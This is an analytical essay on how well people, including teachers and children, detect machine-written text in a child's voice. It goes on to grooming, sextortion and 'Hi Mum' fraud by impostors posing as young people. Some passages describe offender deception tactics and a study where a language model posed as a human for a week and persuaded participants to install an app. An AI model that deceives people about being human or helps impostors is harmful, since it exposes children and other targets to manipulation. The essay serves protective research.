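Adults are generally poor at recognising machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Imitations of children's writing might be easier to recognise, because the text has to be less fluent than a model's usual output as well as pass as human.

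The first well-known test of that idea appeared in The New York Times within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In *Did a Fourth Grader Write This?*, Miller, Playford and colleagues (2022) showed school essays by children and by the chatbot to a fourth-grade teacher, a writing tutor, a Stanford education professor and the children's author Judy Blume. None of the four correctly identified the writer every time.

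The Bangkok Post's reprint, *Did a fourth-grader write this, or Chatbot?*, also includes their reasoning. They found the machine's essay about school lunch easy to spot. It called lunchtime "a great opportunity", expressed gratitude and had no spelling mistakes, while the fourth-graders mentioned braces and "lunch-moms". The same approach failed with essays supposedly by eighth-graders. One of the chatbot's stories had typos, humour and a girl who learns at breakfast that she is president. The tutor found it charming and decided, nervously, that a student had written it. The professor thought a chatbot unlikely to imagine a female president. Four people on a video call are weak evidence, but their reasoning shows how a reader can correctly notice a machine's habits and then wrongly expect its next text to share them.

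No More Marking's *Can teachers spot a ChatGPT essay?* describes a much larger test with younger pupils. The organisation, which runs writing assessments for schools, put eight ChatGPT essays into an assessment of about 50,000 pupils in year 4, aged 8 and 9. Friends and their children copied the essays out by hand. The organisation told the teachers what it had done and offered a prize for finding the essays.

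The eight model-written essays received 112 judgements, each from a different teacher. Two of those teachers flagged an essay, and both flagged the same one. Of the 107 flags teachers made in all, 105 were on essays by real children. Two of the children's essays got four flags each, more than any model-written essay.

Part of this failure comes from the base rate. With 8 fakes among 50,000 essays, a judge who caught every fake and wrongly flagged only one genuine essay in a thousand would still accuse about 50 children. But the base rate can't explain why 110 of the 112 teachers who had a fake in front of them let it pass. They may have been concentrating on the marking and giving little thought to the prize, much as most people read messages without checking whether they are fake. They also didn't know the pupils, and No More Marking points out that a teacher might well notice if a pupil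 she knew suddenly wrote differently.

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) removed the distraction by asking teachers outright whether essays were AI-written. The pupils who wrote the essays were older, in 11th grade in Germany and Switzerland, and were writing in English as a foreign language. ChatGPT wrote one weaker and one stronger essay on the same question. In the first study, 89 trainee teachers in Germany judged two pupils' essays and both ChatGPT essays, knowing that half were AI-written. In the second, 200 mostly experienced, English-speaking teachers did the same, but knew only that some were AI-written. The table shows how often each group called an essay AI-written.

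| Essay | Trainee teachers | Experienced teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, by ChatGPT | 40.2% | 11.0% |
| Weaker, by a pupil | 46.3% | 17.0% |
| Stronger, by ChatGPT | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Stronger, by a pupil | 46.3% | 37.0% |

The trainee teachers were guessing. The experienced teachers did better with stronger essays, suspecting the machine's far more often than the pupils', but they also accused more than a third of the pupils who wrote well. With weaker essays, their experience was a disadvantage. They took clumsy writing as proof of a human author, so they suspected the machine's essay less often than the pupils' own.

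This is the most worrying result for child-voiced text, because such text is deliberately clumsy. However, every teacher saw the same two ChatGPT essays, so the 11% reflects reactions to only one weak essay, and another might have been easier to spot.

Both groups were overconfident. The trainees rated their confidence at about 77% and the experienced teachers at about 80%, but neither group was more confident when it was right. Both were more confident when they thought a pupil had written the essay, so teachers who mistook a generated essay for a pupil's tended to be the most confident.

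People do somewhat better when they can compare two texts. Researchers at the University of California San Diego showed teachers and students at a high school pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* reports that the teachers identified ChatGPT's essay about 70% of the time and the students 62%, where guessing would score 50%. Again, more confident people were no more accurate. This test is unusually easy because the reader knows that exactly one text is fake and can compare its style with a genuine example, which someone who receives a single message can't do.

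More recent work has found broadly similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) collects studies of how well people identify AI-generated material. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written excerpts in the style of German student theses and 64% of human ones. In another, seven instructors could hardly tell machine-generated student questions from real ones. Most of these tests used models that are now old. Current models write better, but readers have also had years of practice, and it isn't obvious whether models or readers have improved more.

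### What the DoppelBot players learned

Researchers have studied children much less often as judges of machine text. The main exception is DoppelBot, the game in which middle schoolers chat with AI doubles of themselves. In the version Schumacher and colleagues studied at a summer camp, three pupils and three doubles chatted under code names for 100 seconds at a time. The pupils then voted on whom to remove, and a player left the game if a majority agreed. On the first day, 79.3% of votes went to a bot. The figure rose to 86.7% on the second day, even though the doubles had more information about the pupils.

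At the first vote in this game, each pupil can choose among five other players, three of whom are bots, so a random vote is correct 60% of the time. But pupils also know which bot is their own double, because it claims to be them. A pupil who always votes for that double is right every time without judging anyone else. A pupil who ignores the double and picks at random from the other two bots and two pupils is right half the time.

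The score treats all these votes alike, so it can't be converted directly into skill. Suppose that pupils voted for their own double in a share x of cases and guessed among the others in the rest. Their accuracy would be

x + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + 0.5x

which equals 79.3% when x is about 0.59. Pupils could therefore have reached the first day's score by voting for their own double three times in five and tossing a coin otherwise. The chance level also moves during the game. If a bot has gone out, a random vote is right 50% of the time, and if a pupil has gone out, 75%.

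There is other evidence that the pupils could tell. Two of the researchers read the full transcripts afterwards and identified players correctly about 92% of the time on both days, so the chats contained usable clues. Their steady score also suggests that the pupils probably didn't improve just because the second day was easier. The statistical evidence for that improvement is weak, though. With a p-value of 0.10, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if nothing had changed. A separate analysis of 215 individual votes showed a clearer improvement, but pupils in the same game influence each other, and some can vote with the majority without having noticed anything themselves.

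The change in how they played is more convincing than the change in their scores. At first, many pupils judged by style, looking for repeated phrases, perfect grammar and slang that was slightly off, such as "fam", which one pupil said nobody had used in about three years. Some of these clues worked, and the bots' messages were also far longer, averaging about 33 characters to the pupils' 9. But judging by style also led pupils to vote out real classmates. One admitted removing a boy because he "was talking like an AI". Another said that children don't use grammar when they type, though some do.

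By the second day, the pupils relied more on things they knew and the bots did not. Messages that tested the bots in this way rose from 3.0% to 15.4% of the total, and messages that coordinated votes roughly doubled, while random chatter fell from 37.7% to 9.0%. One pupil asked what colour the wall was, and also found that a bot counted six "people" in a chat where the pupils knew there were three. Another asked for a full last name. The pupils also noticed that the bots kept announcing their hobbies, which friends don't need to do.

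Imitating a twelve-year-old's spelling more closely wouldn't help a bot answer these questions, because they don't test writing style. But they depend on the asker sharing something with the other person, such as a room or a class. A stranger in an online game is in a different room, so they can name any wall colour. An adult who uses a model to write the messages can also step in and answer the questions themselves.

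The game was still easier than real life. The bots ran on a small model and, as Schumacher and colleagues note, the pupils were on the lookout for machines, whereas people online normally assume they are talking to a human. The Isis pupils show how much a warning matters. They had none and mostly didn't look for impostors, while pupils in the game mostly found the bots. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the Isis impostors were human.

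### When judgement helps, and whether education is enough

Knowing the supposed writer helps people spot an imitation, and this is one of the few advantages that should last as models improve. A mother reading a message in her son's name is in a much better position than a moderator reading one from an unknown account. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) tested imitations built from one person's private messages. Strangers chose some of the simulated answers at least as often as the person's real ones, while acquaintances chose the real ones most often. Only five strangers and seven acquaintances took part, so the result supports the value of knowing the writer but doesn't settle it.

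The second premise looks sound for that moderator and for a child chatting with a stranger. Readers who have no warning, little text and nothing to compare it with mostly believe what they read. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments put unwarned children in a chat with a current model posing as a stranger their age. Isis suggests that researchers could run such an experiment. In Isis, the school told parents and let them withdraw their children, an adult stayed in the room throughout, and the pupils learned afterwards what had happened.

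*Beyond Detection* (2026) argues that if people can learn to recognise AI-generated text, this should become a core skill for teachers and students. Its main evidence is an experiment from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), in which five people who often use language models for writing judged whether each of 300 non-fiction articles was AI-generated. Their majority verdict was wrong for one article. People without this experience did no better than chance.

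The five could recognise AI-written text, but that skill may not carry over to a model posing as a child. They had whole articles to read and could mark the passages that seemed AI-written. The signs they noticed included "AI vocabulary", formality and a lack of originality, which appear when a model writes in its own voice. A model playing a child doesn't write in that voice, and many children's messages are too short to be original. Ordinary familiarity with chatbots isn't enough either, since experience with ChatGPT did not predict who would do well in the San Diego experiment.

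Training has had mixed results. Teaching people to recognise GPT-3's writing raised their accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), half of the 254 Czech readers were told after each text whether they had been right, and they became more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy. The others, who were told only at the end, made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

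That comparison explains why experience alone doesn't teach people to spot impostors. A child who has chatted with an impostor posing as a twelve-year-old isn't told afterwards who it really was. If nothing bad happens, the child takes the chat as another example of how twelve-year-olds sound. Lessons can supply that feedback, as the Isis debriefing and DoppelBot's final screen did. But they need updating as models change, and they can make children suspicious of classmates who write neatly.

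Education works better when it teaches children what not to rely on. The Isis pupils trusted slang, shared worries and a stated age, and a half-hour lesson can show them that anyone can fake these. It can also teach them to check a message sent in a friend's name by ringing the friend, which works whether a person or a language model wrote it. When the message is from a stranger, there is often nobody to ring, and the safe rule is then to treat the stranger's age as unknown. But children who play online games often talk to people they have met only there, and a child who follows the rule strictly has to be wary of real twelve-year-olds too.

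## Posing as a young stranger: grooming and sexual extortion

Grooming means building a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. Researchers have usually treated it as deceptive by definition, because the adult hides the reason for being friendly. Broome, Izura and Davies (2024), in *An investigation of the linguistic and deceptive characteristics of online grooming types*, define it without reference to deception, as building an emotional connection online to exploit another person's vulnerabilities. They argue that not every groomer builds trust by deceiving. An adult can also hide their motive without hiding their age, and only adults who hide their age have a use for text written in a child's voice.

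In financial sextortion, an offender obtains or fakes a sexual image of someone and demands money to keep it private. Other blackmailers demand more images or sexual acts instead. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Coffren (2025) said that grooming can go on for months, but financial sextortion sometimes takes only hours. Coffren heads the exploited children division of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the central US hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation.

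The third premise in the case for detection is that machine-written text in a child's voice causes harm that would not otherwise occur. This is true of grooming and sexual extortion only if offenders gain something by passing as young and a language model helps them gain more than they could by writing the messages themselves.

### Groomers who give their real age

Two Swansea University studies, covering more than 250 groomers in all, found none who posed as a child, according to the Guardian's *Online grooming of children often 'alarmingly fast', researchers find* (2016). Most gave their true age. The researchers have challenged the popular idea that groomers usually pose as children. However, the groomers were aged 18 to 65 and claimed to be 16 to 61, so at least one adult claimed to be 16, an age that many definitions of a child include.

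Chance is unlikely to explain this result. If even 2% of the groomers in such conversations posed as children, the probability of finding none among 250 would be 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%.

Other studies have found more deception, but they count more kinds of lies. The Conversation's *We analysed online groomers conversations*, an article about the Swansea research, reports that 5% to 33% of groomers use identity deception, which includes lying about age, location or appearance. Because a 50-year-old who claims to be 40 is counted, the share who claim to be children is probably well below these figures.

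The Swansea researchers also looked for signs of lying in how groomers write. In 64 conversations, totalling about 150,000 words, they measured features that psychologists associate with honesty or deceit, such as emotional words and the pronouns "I" and "you". Some features suggested honesty and others deceit. Broome and colleagues did a similar analysis of 57 conversations, which they sorted by three types of groomer from an earlier European study. Groomers of one type adapt to each victim and often use several identities at once, so the researchers expected their language to be the most deceptive, but they found no difference between the types. These methods can't establish whether a stated age is true, because people state a false age in much the same words as a true one.

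Groomers who tell the truth about their age are no less dangerous than those who lie. In the BBC's *Online groomers more honest to victims, study finds*, Broome explains that children can become emotionally involved before they realise something is wrong, and then feel too guilty to tell anyone. The researchers worry that honesty makes this worse, because the child is more likely to believe the relationship is real. A tool that looks for adults posing as children would not help a child in this position.

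Offenders' decisions to lie may depend on what they want. Bergen, Davidson and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of using identity deception and suggesting secrecy*, questioned adults who said that they had interacted sexually with a stranger online in the past year. For 136 of them, the stranger was a child or adolescent. Within this group, those who lied about their identity were more likely to receive a sexual picture from the child, but most kinds of lie were associated with a lower chance of meeting offline. Lying was about as common in this group as among the 640 adults whose contact was another adult.

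One likely explanation is that an adult who has claimed to be 14 can't turn up to a meeting without exposing the lie. Causation could also run the other way, since people who never intend to meet anyone may feel freer to lie. Either way, researchers should expect to find less deception among offenders seeking meetings than among those seeking images.

### What conversations with decoys leave out

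The groomers in the two Swansea studies were all writing to adults posing as children. Their conversations came from the Perverted Justice Foundation, an American organisation whose volunteers acted as decoys in chat rooms and reported adults who approached them for sex. A decoy can't provide a sexual image of a child or appear on camera as one, so an offender who wants only images may give up early, while one who wants a meeting has more reason to keep writing.

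The bias isn't total. Broome and colleagues classed 20 of their 57 conversations, which came from the same organisation, as focused on sexual contact online. But even a partial bias can have a large effect. Let p be the true share of groomers who pose as children. Let r be how many times more likely a groomer who does not pose as a child is to end up in the sample. The share that researchers see is then

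p / (p + r(1 − p))

Suppose that 30% of groomers pose as children and that r is 5. About 8% of the groomers in the sample would then be posing as children, or about 20 people among 250. For a sample of 250 to have even a 5% chance of containing none, r would have to be about 35. Decoy conversations may therefore miss a good deal of age deception, but they would have to be extremely unrepresentative to miss all of it if it were this common.

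Decoys are also a poor guide to how real children respond. Chiang and Grant (2018), in *Deceptive Identity Performance*, studied one offender's conversations with actual victims and found forceful persuasion and blackmail, which studies of decoys had not reported. Real children may resist more than decoys do and so face more coercion. The offender, a man in his early twenties, also posed as a 15-year-old, which none of the Swansea groomers had done.

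Findings from open chat rooms, where an adult can approach a teenager without claiming to be anyone else, may not carry over to the services that victims name most often. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, asked young Australians who had been victims of online sexual offences where the offences took place. The most common answers were Snapchat (59.0%), Instagram (28.4%) and Discord (20.7%).

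### What victims can report

Surveying victims avoids the problem with decoys, but victims can report only what they know or believe about the offender's age. *Prevalence of Online Sexual Offenses Against Children in the US* (Finkelhor, Turner and Colburn, 2022) surveyed 2,639 American adults aged 18 to 28 about their childhoods. Respondents did not know the offender's age or gave no answer in 74.3% of unwanted online solicitations and 40.6% of sextortion cases.

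Respondents said the offender was under 18 in another 31.4% of the sextortion cases. Many of these offenders really were young, since sextortion often involves a current or former partner, and victims knew the offender offline in 45.8% of cases. But a 30-year-old stranger who successfully posed as a 15-year-old would also be in this group.

A survey's wording can exclude such offenders altogether. The table compares the US survey with three from Australia. The first is the Australian Child Maltreatment Study. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published results from that study in *1 in 4 girls sexually propositioned online before adulthood*. Cubitt and colleagues repeated the study's questions in a second survey in March and April 2026. Adelaide University released the results of the third in September 2026.

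| Survey | Who answered | Offenders included | Share affected | An adult who passed as a child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2021 | 2,639 people aged 18 to 28 | Known or presumed adults | 5.4% groomed before 18 | Left out |
| Australia, 2021 | 3,500 people aged 16 to 24 | Adults | 17.7% solicited before 18 | Left out |
| Australia, March to April 2026 | 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 | Adults | 11.3% solicited before 18 | Left out |
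| Australia, September 2026 | About 300 children aged 10 to 17 | Any stranger online | Nearly two thirds in the past year | Included, along with real children |

In the surveys that counted only adult offenders, victims who later discovered the deception could report it, but those who never discovered it would have no reason to mention an adult. In the 2021 Australian study, 86.7% of the offenders were complete strangers, so most victims had no independent way to check what they were told.

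The Adelaide researchers avoided this problem by asking about all strangers, whatever age the child took them to be. Many of the children often believed they were communicating with another child. Katie Logos, who led the research, says this raises concerns about adults who pose as children to gain trust, but also that some of the strangers may really have been young. The university doesn't give the percentage of children who held this belief, and the researchers could not check who the strangers were. The survey therefore supports the narrower conclusion that children seldom doubt a stranger who claims to be young. The failure of pupils in the Isis experiment to spot disguised adults is consistent with this.

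InDaily's *Do your parents check your phone?* (2026) presents the two-thirds figure as 66% of Australian children, but the university describes the survey as a snapshot, not a national estimate. The researchers counted a wide range of behaviour, including strangers asking about a child's life or discussing common interests, which new friends also do. Almost a third of the children had received direct requests for sexual information or interaction. About one in five had been asked by someone they knew only online to meet or to send photos or videos of themselves.

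Earlier studies mostly found that between 5% and 30% of children receive grooming-related messages. Logos attributes the higher figure to the broader range of behaviour and the inclusion of all strangers. eSafety's *The online experiences of children in Australia* reports that 17% of 10- to 17-year-olds had experienced grooming-type behaviour.

Preliminary results from an eSafety study come closer to measuring deception. Giannini's *Saying something creepy* reports that almost 60% of perpetrators deceived the child, for example by seeming younger than they were or by claiming similar interests. That is about twice the top of the range in The Conversation, but it would count a 40-year-old who gave his real age and lied about liking a game, so we can't tell from it how many perpetrators claimed to be children.

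### False peers in financial sextortion

The evidence is much clearer for financial sextortion, in which offenders regularly pose as young people. For *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024), the US child-protection organisation Thorn searched more than 15 million reports that NCMEC received between 2020 and 2023. In the sextortion cases it found, offenders often appeared to be impersonating someone of about the victim's age. Boys aged 14 to 17 made up 90% of the victims.

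These offenders want money and don't need to meet the victim, so they avoid the main risk of claiming a false age. Many are far away, and Thorn found links to Nigeria or Côte d'Ivoire in 47% of the reports. Thorn also suggests that a false age may help offenders on services that limit contact between adults and minors, which would make the deception more useful now than it was in open chat rooms.

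NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up almost 40% from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). The increase is not necessarily all new crime. Most reports come from online services, and a US law passed in May 2024 required them to report online enticement, the wider category that includes sextortion. Coffren says this law largely explains the recent rise in enticement reports. The number of reports also differs from the number of victims, because some victims tell nobody and others may appear in several reports.

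Coffren says that NCMEC knows of more than three dozen teenage boys who have killed themselves since 2021 after financial sextortion, most of whom had no known history of mental illness or suicidal thoughts. NCMEC advises victims to get help before deciding whether to pay, since paying rarely stops the blackmail.

Sexual extortion does not always depend on the offender posing as a child. Among the reports that explained how the offender got the images, 11% came from victims who had sent no sexual image and were threatened with a fake one. Coffren warns that image generators make this easier, since an offender can now turn an ordinary photograph from social media into a sexual one without ever talking to the child. In such cases, a check on the writer's age or on how the messages were written would come too late or find nothing.

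### One offender and many children

Two criminal cases from autumn 2026 show how many children one person can reach. In October, a US judge sentenced a 23-year-old man from Georgia to 16 years and 10 months in prison. He had posed online as a boy his victims' age and coerced girls as young as nine into producing sexual images. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta man poses as a child to trick young girls* (2026) reports that he communicated with hundreds of girls. In November, Manga's *Online Predator posed as Teenage Boy 'Reece' to groom 70 Girls* (2026) reported that a major investigation had uncovered 70 victims of another man who had posed as a teenager.

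There is no sign that a language model wrote the messages in the Georgia case. WSB-TV attributes the deception to the man, and the investigation began in 2022, after a mother reported what had happened to her daughter. ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. He could have used a chatbot later, but he had already learned to pass as a child without one. Manga's summary of the other case does not mention AI.

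These numbers bear on an article in The Conversation, which argues that groomers could not keep up elaborate lies with the dozens or even hundreds of children they often contact to improve their chances. If that is right, it helps to explain why the Swansea researchers found so little deception. It would also make language models more dangerous, since software that kept track of the lies could let offenders deceive many more children. If offenders can already deceive hundreds of children by hand, a model would add less to the danger.

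Chiang and Grant's study is the best test of the argument. The offender pleaded guilty to 45 charges covering 14 months between 2009 and 2011. Police gave the researchers about 2,500 chat logs, each with a different target. If the logs cover the same 14 months, he approached about six new people a day.

The researchers picked 20 of the longer conversations at random. Sixteen of the victims had given their ages, which ranged from 12 to 15. In these 20 conversations alone, the man used 17 personas and presented five of them as 15 to 17 years old. All but three victims encountered more than one persona, and one encountered nine. Contact lasted from a single day to almost a year.

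He lied despite having 2,500 conversations to manage. Most needed little upkeep, because the shorter ones often ran to fewer than ten lines and mostly came to nothing. He also used the same personas with different victims. The effort of lying depends more on how many different stories an offender has to keep straight than on how many children he tells them to.

But he made the mistake of presenting two of his female personas as mixed-race to some victims and not to others. The one persona that behaved as a friend or boyfriend also had the most in common with him, which gives the Swansea argument some support. Perhaps a closer relationship is easier to fake when more of the persona is true. One offender's case can't show what is usual, but it suggests that contacting many children limits long, intimate deception much more than the brief deception that financial sextortion requires.

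### What a language model could add

A model could help an offender write to more children, write in other languages and remember what each persona has claimed. The best evidence about all three comes from scams in which criminals befriend adults by text and then persuade them to put money into fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to do the work.

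In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, and the other 13% did everything else, including taking the victims' money. This split gives a rough upper limit on the gain from automation. Suppose a model did all of the first group's work at no cost, and the second group was already fully occupied. If the first group's staff moved to the remaining work, the operation could handle at most 1/0.13, or about 7.7, times as many victims without hiring anyone.

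Offenders may well gain less from using language models for financial sextortion. Thorn found offenders using extremely similar or even identical threats against different victims, in reports that mostly predate the wide use of chatbots. Offenders who copy and paste already spend little time writing, and other work, such as finding victims and collecting money, would still take time even if a model wrote every message.

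Fluency in the victim's language is a more convincing advantage. An offender in Côte d'Ivoire, where the official language is French, may be trying to pass for a teenager from Ohio. In one report that Coffren describes, an offender who appeared to be in Côte d'Ivoire wrote English that reads like a word-for-word translation. Those messages were threats, sent after the offender had stopped pretending to be a friend, but the same English would look odd from a supposed classmate. A model can write fluent English for the offender, which removes a clue that a child might have noticed.

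Scam workers already use models in this way. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of their interviewees about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They routinely used it to translate, polish drafts and suggest replies. Fewer than 35% described trials in which one worker used a model to keep several conversations going at once. None reported a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

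If sextortion networks use models in the same way, a person will usually remain in the conversation, and a model will help write some of it. Detectors would then have to handle a mixture of human and machine writing. But the interviewees came from large, organised compounds, while Coffren describes many sextortion offenders as members of loosely coordinated networks, so the two groups may use models differently.

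It is hard to judge whether a model would keep a persona more consistent than a person would. A model with access to earlier messages can check what the persona has already said, which a person handling 40 conversations may forget to do. But when models play children over a whole conversation, their sentences grow too long and complex, and simulated pupils reveal knowledge they aren't supposed to have.

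Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model can keep up a false identity for a week. Each participant texted two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was a language model. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. All participants were adults, both partners posed as adults, and the conversations stayed platonic. At the end, participants rated how much they trusted each partner. On the last day, each partner also asked them to install a harmless app.

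Participants trusted the model more than the human partners overall (p = 0.007), and the gap was clearest for emotional trust. The difference in how reliable the partners seemed could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.076). The model persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) to install the app, while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as a good listener.

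The human partners, though, were people from a university who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular work. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably have done better. The human partners also recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some of the gap may come from the apps. With so few people, a handful of different decisions would have changed the percentages considerably.

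As an analogy for grooming, the experiment shows that a model can give someone steady attention for a week without being caught, and that people can warm to it. It can't show whether a model could pass as a child for that long, or how children would respond. Some participants briefly doubted that the model was human, usually because it knew so much, and such wide knowledge would look stranger in a supposed twelve-year-old than in an adult.

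Untrained adults can already pass as children in a short chat, so a model's main contribution is unlikely to be a more believable age. It could matter more in the weeks of friendly conversation that some groomers rely on, because it could do work that takes a person a lot of time and attention. The added harm would then come from one offender maintaining more relationships for longer. This is a reasonable inference from the scam research, but nobody has measured it with children, and ethical constraints make it unlikely that anyone will run the same experiment on them.

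### Whether offenders already use models to pose as children

Coffren lists several ways offenders use generative AI to exploit children. Two involve text. Offenders have chatbots pretend to be children in sexual conversations, and they ask chatbots for guidance on committing abuse. In the first case, the offender knows that the child is a chatbot. The list does not include using a model to pose as a child and deceive a real one.

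NCMEC's totals for AI are easy to misread. It received 440,419 reports connected with generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from about 67,000 in all of 2024. Coffren attributes part of the rise to a small number of AI companies that began to screen for known abuse images and report them. Over the same six months, the public sent NCMEC 75 reports of financial sextortion involving AI. Coffren mentions these when discussing fake sexual images, and the testimony does not link them to machine-written messages.

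The survey by Cubitt and colleagues is the only one of these sources that asked victims directly. Of the young people whom an adult had solicited online, 8.6% said that AI was involved. That is roughly 18 people, or about 1% of everyone surveyed. Given the sample size, the true percentage among those solicited could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.8%. The question covered images, voices and chatbots together, so it is unknown how many of the 18 had received machine-written text, let alone text written as if by a child.

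Cubitt and colleagues think their figure is probably too low. They counted "I don't know" answers as cases without AI, and they point out that victims can't readily tell when an offender has used AI to seem younger. The question was also about adults, so anyone who still believes the offender was a teenager would have answered no before AI came up. However, some victims may have suspected AI where there was none.

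None of this evidence documents a case in which an offender used a language model to write as a child to a real child. Europol, police forces and AI companies publish accounts of misuse that may well include such a case. At least one offender has probably tried this, since scam workers use the same tools every day. But the vast majority of the evidence of harm from people posing as peers doesn't involve machine-written text, and much of it predates capable chatbots.

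The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that offenders rarely use chatbots to pose as children, because hardly anyone can see it happening. The child sees only the finished message, the messaging company doesn't know how the sender wrote it, and the chatbot company doesn't know who will receive it. Firm evidence will probably come first from criminal cases, because investigators who seize an offender's devices may find both the messages to children and a record of the chatbot drafting them.

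## Fraud in a child's name, and checking who wrote the message

People also pose as children for money, because others may send it to help a child in trouble. Some claim to be the recipient's own son or daughter, while others invent a child and appeal to strangers. A mother can compare a message with how her son usually writes, or call his number, but a donor can't check a letter from an unknown child in these ways.

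### The "Hi Mum" fraud

A parent gets a text or WhatsApp message from an unknown number. The sender calls them Mum or Dad, says their phone is lost or broken, and soon asks for money for a new phone or an urgent bill. According to The Independent's *WhatsApp scam known as ‘hi mum’ evolving at ‘breakneck speed’, expert warns*, the sender also claims to be locked out of their bank account, which explains why the money has to go to an account the parent doesn't recognise.

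The story gives an innocent reason for almost everything that might look suspicious, and the urgency leaves little time to think. *Father's Day scam alert* (Pickard-Whitehead, 2026) describes pressure as the stage between the opening message and the request for payment. The UK bank Virgin Money (2026) warns that repeated follow-up messages push people to act before they check. The sender can do all this without writing like a particular person or even knowing the child's name.

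The supposed child in a "Hi Mum" message is often an adult. Official loss figures don't give ages, but people who ask their parents for help with the rent are usually grown up. Many of these messages are therefore not written in a child's voice, because the parent believes an adult wrote them.

The table shows how much people have reported losing. The first Australian figure comes from the ACCC (2022), the country's consumer regulator. The second comes from The Independent's *Australians have lost over $7m to ‘hi mum’ text message scam* (2022) and is also based on the regulator's data. Action Fraud, the UK's national reporting centre for fraud, published the first British figure and released the second after a freedom of information request. The last figure comes from the bank Santander UK (2026).

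| Place and period | What the figure counts | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, January to July 2022 | More than 1,150 victims | A$2.6 million |
| Australia, 2022, published later in the year | At least 11,100 victims | A$7.2 million |
| UK, 3 February to 21 June 2022 | 1,235 reports of false friends or relatives on WhatsApp | £1.5 million |
| UK, 2023 to 2025 | "Hi Mum" and "Hi Dad" texts | £226,744 |
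| One UK bank, first half of 2026 | "Hi Dad" claims by customers | £160,000 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. The average Australian loss fell from about A$2,260 to A$650 within months, perhaps because the later count includes people who reported a message without losing money. In the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), 85.9% of reports to Australia's Scamwatch service came from people who had lost nothing.

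British losses seem to have fallen sharply after 2022, but the two police figures may not count the same things. Santander UK customers claimed £160,000 in half a year, about 70% of the national total for 2023 to 2025. Either the fraud has grown sharply since then or, more likely, the national total misses many cases. The Santander figure is for claims before any refunds, and includes fraud by AI-generated phone call as well as by text.

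The fraud is widespread but accounts for a small share of the money people lose to scams. Virgin Money cites a survey in which 35% of UK consumers had received a "Hi Mum" or "Hi Dad" message. In the United States, *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) lists impersonation of family and friends among its top ten types of scam. But the £160,000 is less than half a percent of the £36 million that Santander UK's customers reported losing to all scams in the same period.

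### What an imitation of the real child would add

For "Hi Mum" messages, there is little evidence for the third premise, that machine-written text adds harm. Thousands of Australians had reported the fraud by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out. The later figures don't separate messages written by a language model from those written by a person.

Where the sources mention AI, they mostly mean AI-generated voices, and a check on written style can't stop a scam phone call. Santander UK's head of fraud risk told The Independent that the bank was hearing of fraudsters sending voice notes made with AI. In the United States, losses to "distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, exceeded $5 million in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*, a trade-press account of the bureau's annual figures.

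A language model could still help with the text. Workers in investment scams already use ChatGPT to polish and translate their messages, and "Hi Mum" fraudsters could do the same. This would make their English fluent, but imitating a particular daughter would also require samples of her writing. A fraudster who has taken over her account has those samples, but can also write to her mother from the real account, which is probably more convincing than any imitation of style.

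Style matters more when the deception has to last. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) cites several murders in which the killer wrote as the victim. In 2001, the killer of Danielle Jones, a 15-year-old English schoolgirl, used her phone to text her family. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a cruise in 2012 and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists later showed that he put them in different places in the sentence than she did.

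A "Hi Mum" fraudster needs the parent to believe the story only until the money has gone. A good imitation of the child's writing would fool some parents who would otherwise have noticed odd wording, but not those who ring their child before paying. Imitating style therefore probably adds little harm in mass fraud. It could add much more when someone targets one family and has the child's messages to copy from.

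### Appeals from invented children

A person can write to a charity, a newspaper, a public official or a court in the name of an invented child. In a well-known case from before language models, *A Rock and a Hard Place* (1993) was published as the memoir of Anthony Godby Johnson, a teenage boy with AIDS. Someone using his name befriended people by telephone, including the novelist Armistead Maupin, but journalists who investigated could not establish that he existed.

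Sustaining a character like that takes years of work. A language model could do much of the writing and invent many different children. Models are better suited to single letters than to long conversations, because simulated children tend to give themselves away over many turns. The number of invented children matters most when the aim is to influence opinion. An official who receives 200 letters from 200 apparent pupils might take them as evidence of what children in the area think, while a single invented pupil would hardly affect the official's decision.

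### How authorship verification works

Authorship verification relies on habits that writers rarely think about, such as how they use commas, small grammatical words and set phrases. To test whether a particular person wrote a disputed text, an analyst works through these steps:

1. Collect writing that the person definitely produced, preferably of the same kind as the disputed text.
2. Prepare both sets of text in the same way. Analysts often replace nouns, verbs and other topic words with labels for their part of speech, so that two messages about football don't match merely because both are about football.
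3. Measure how similar the two sets are in the habits that remain.
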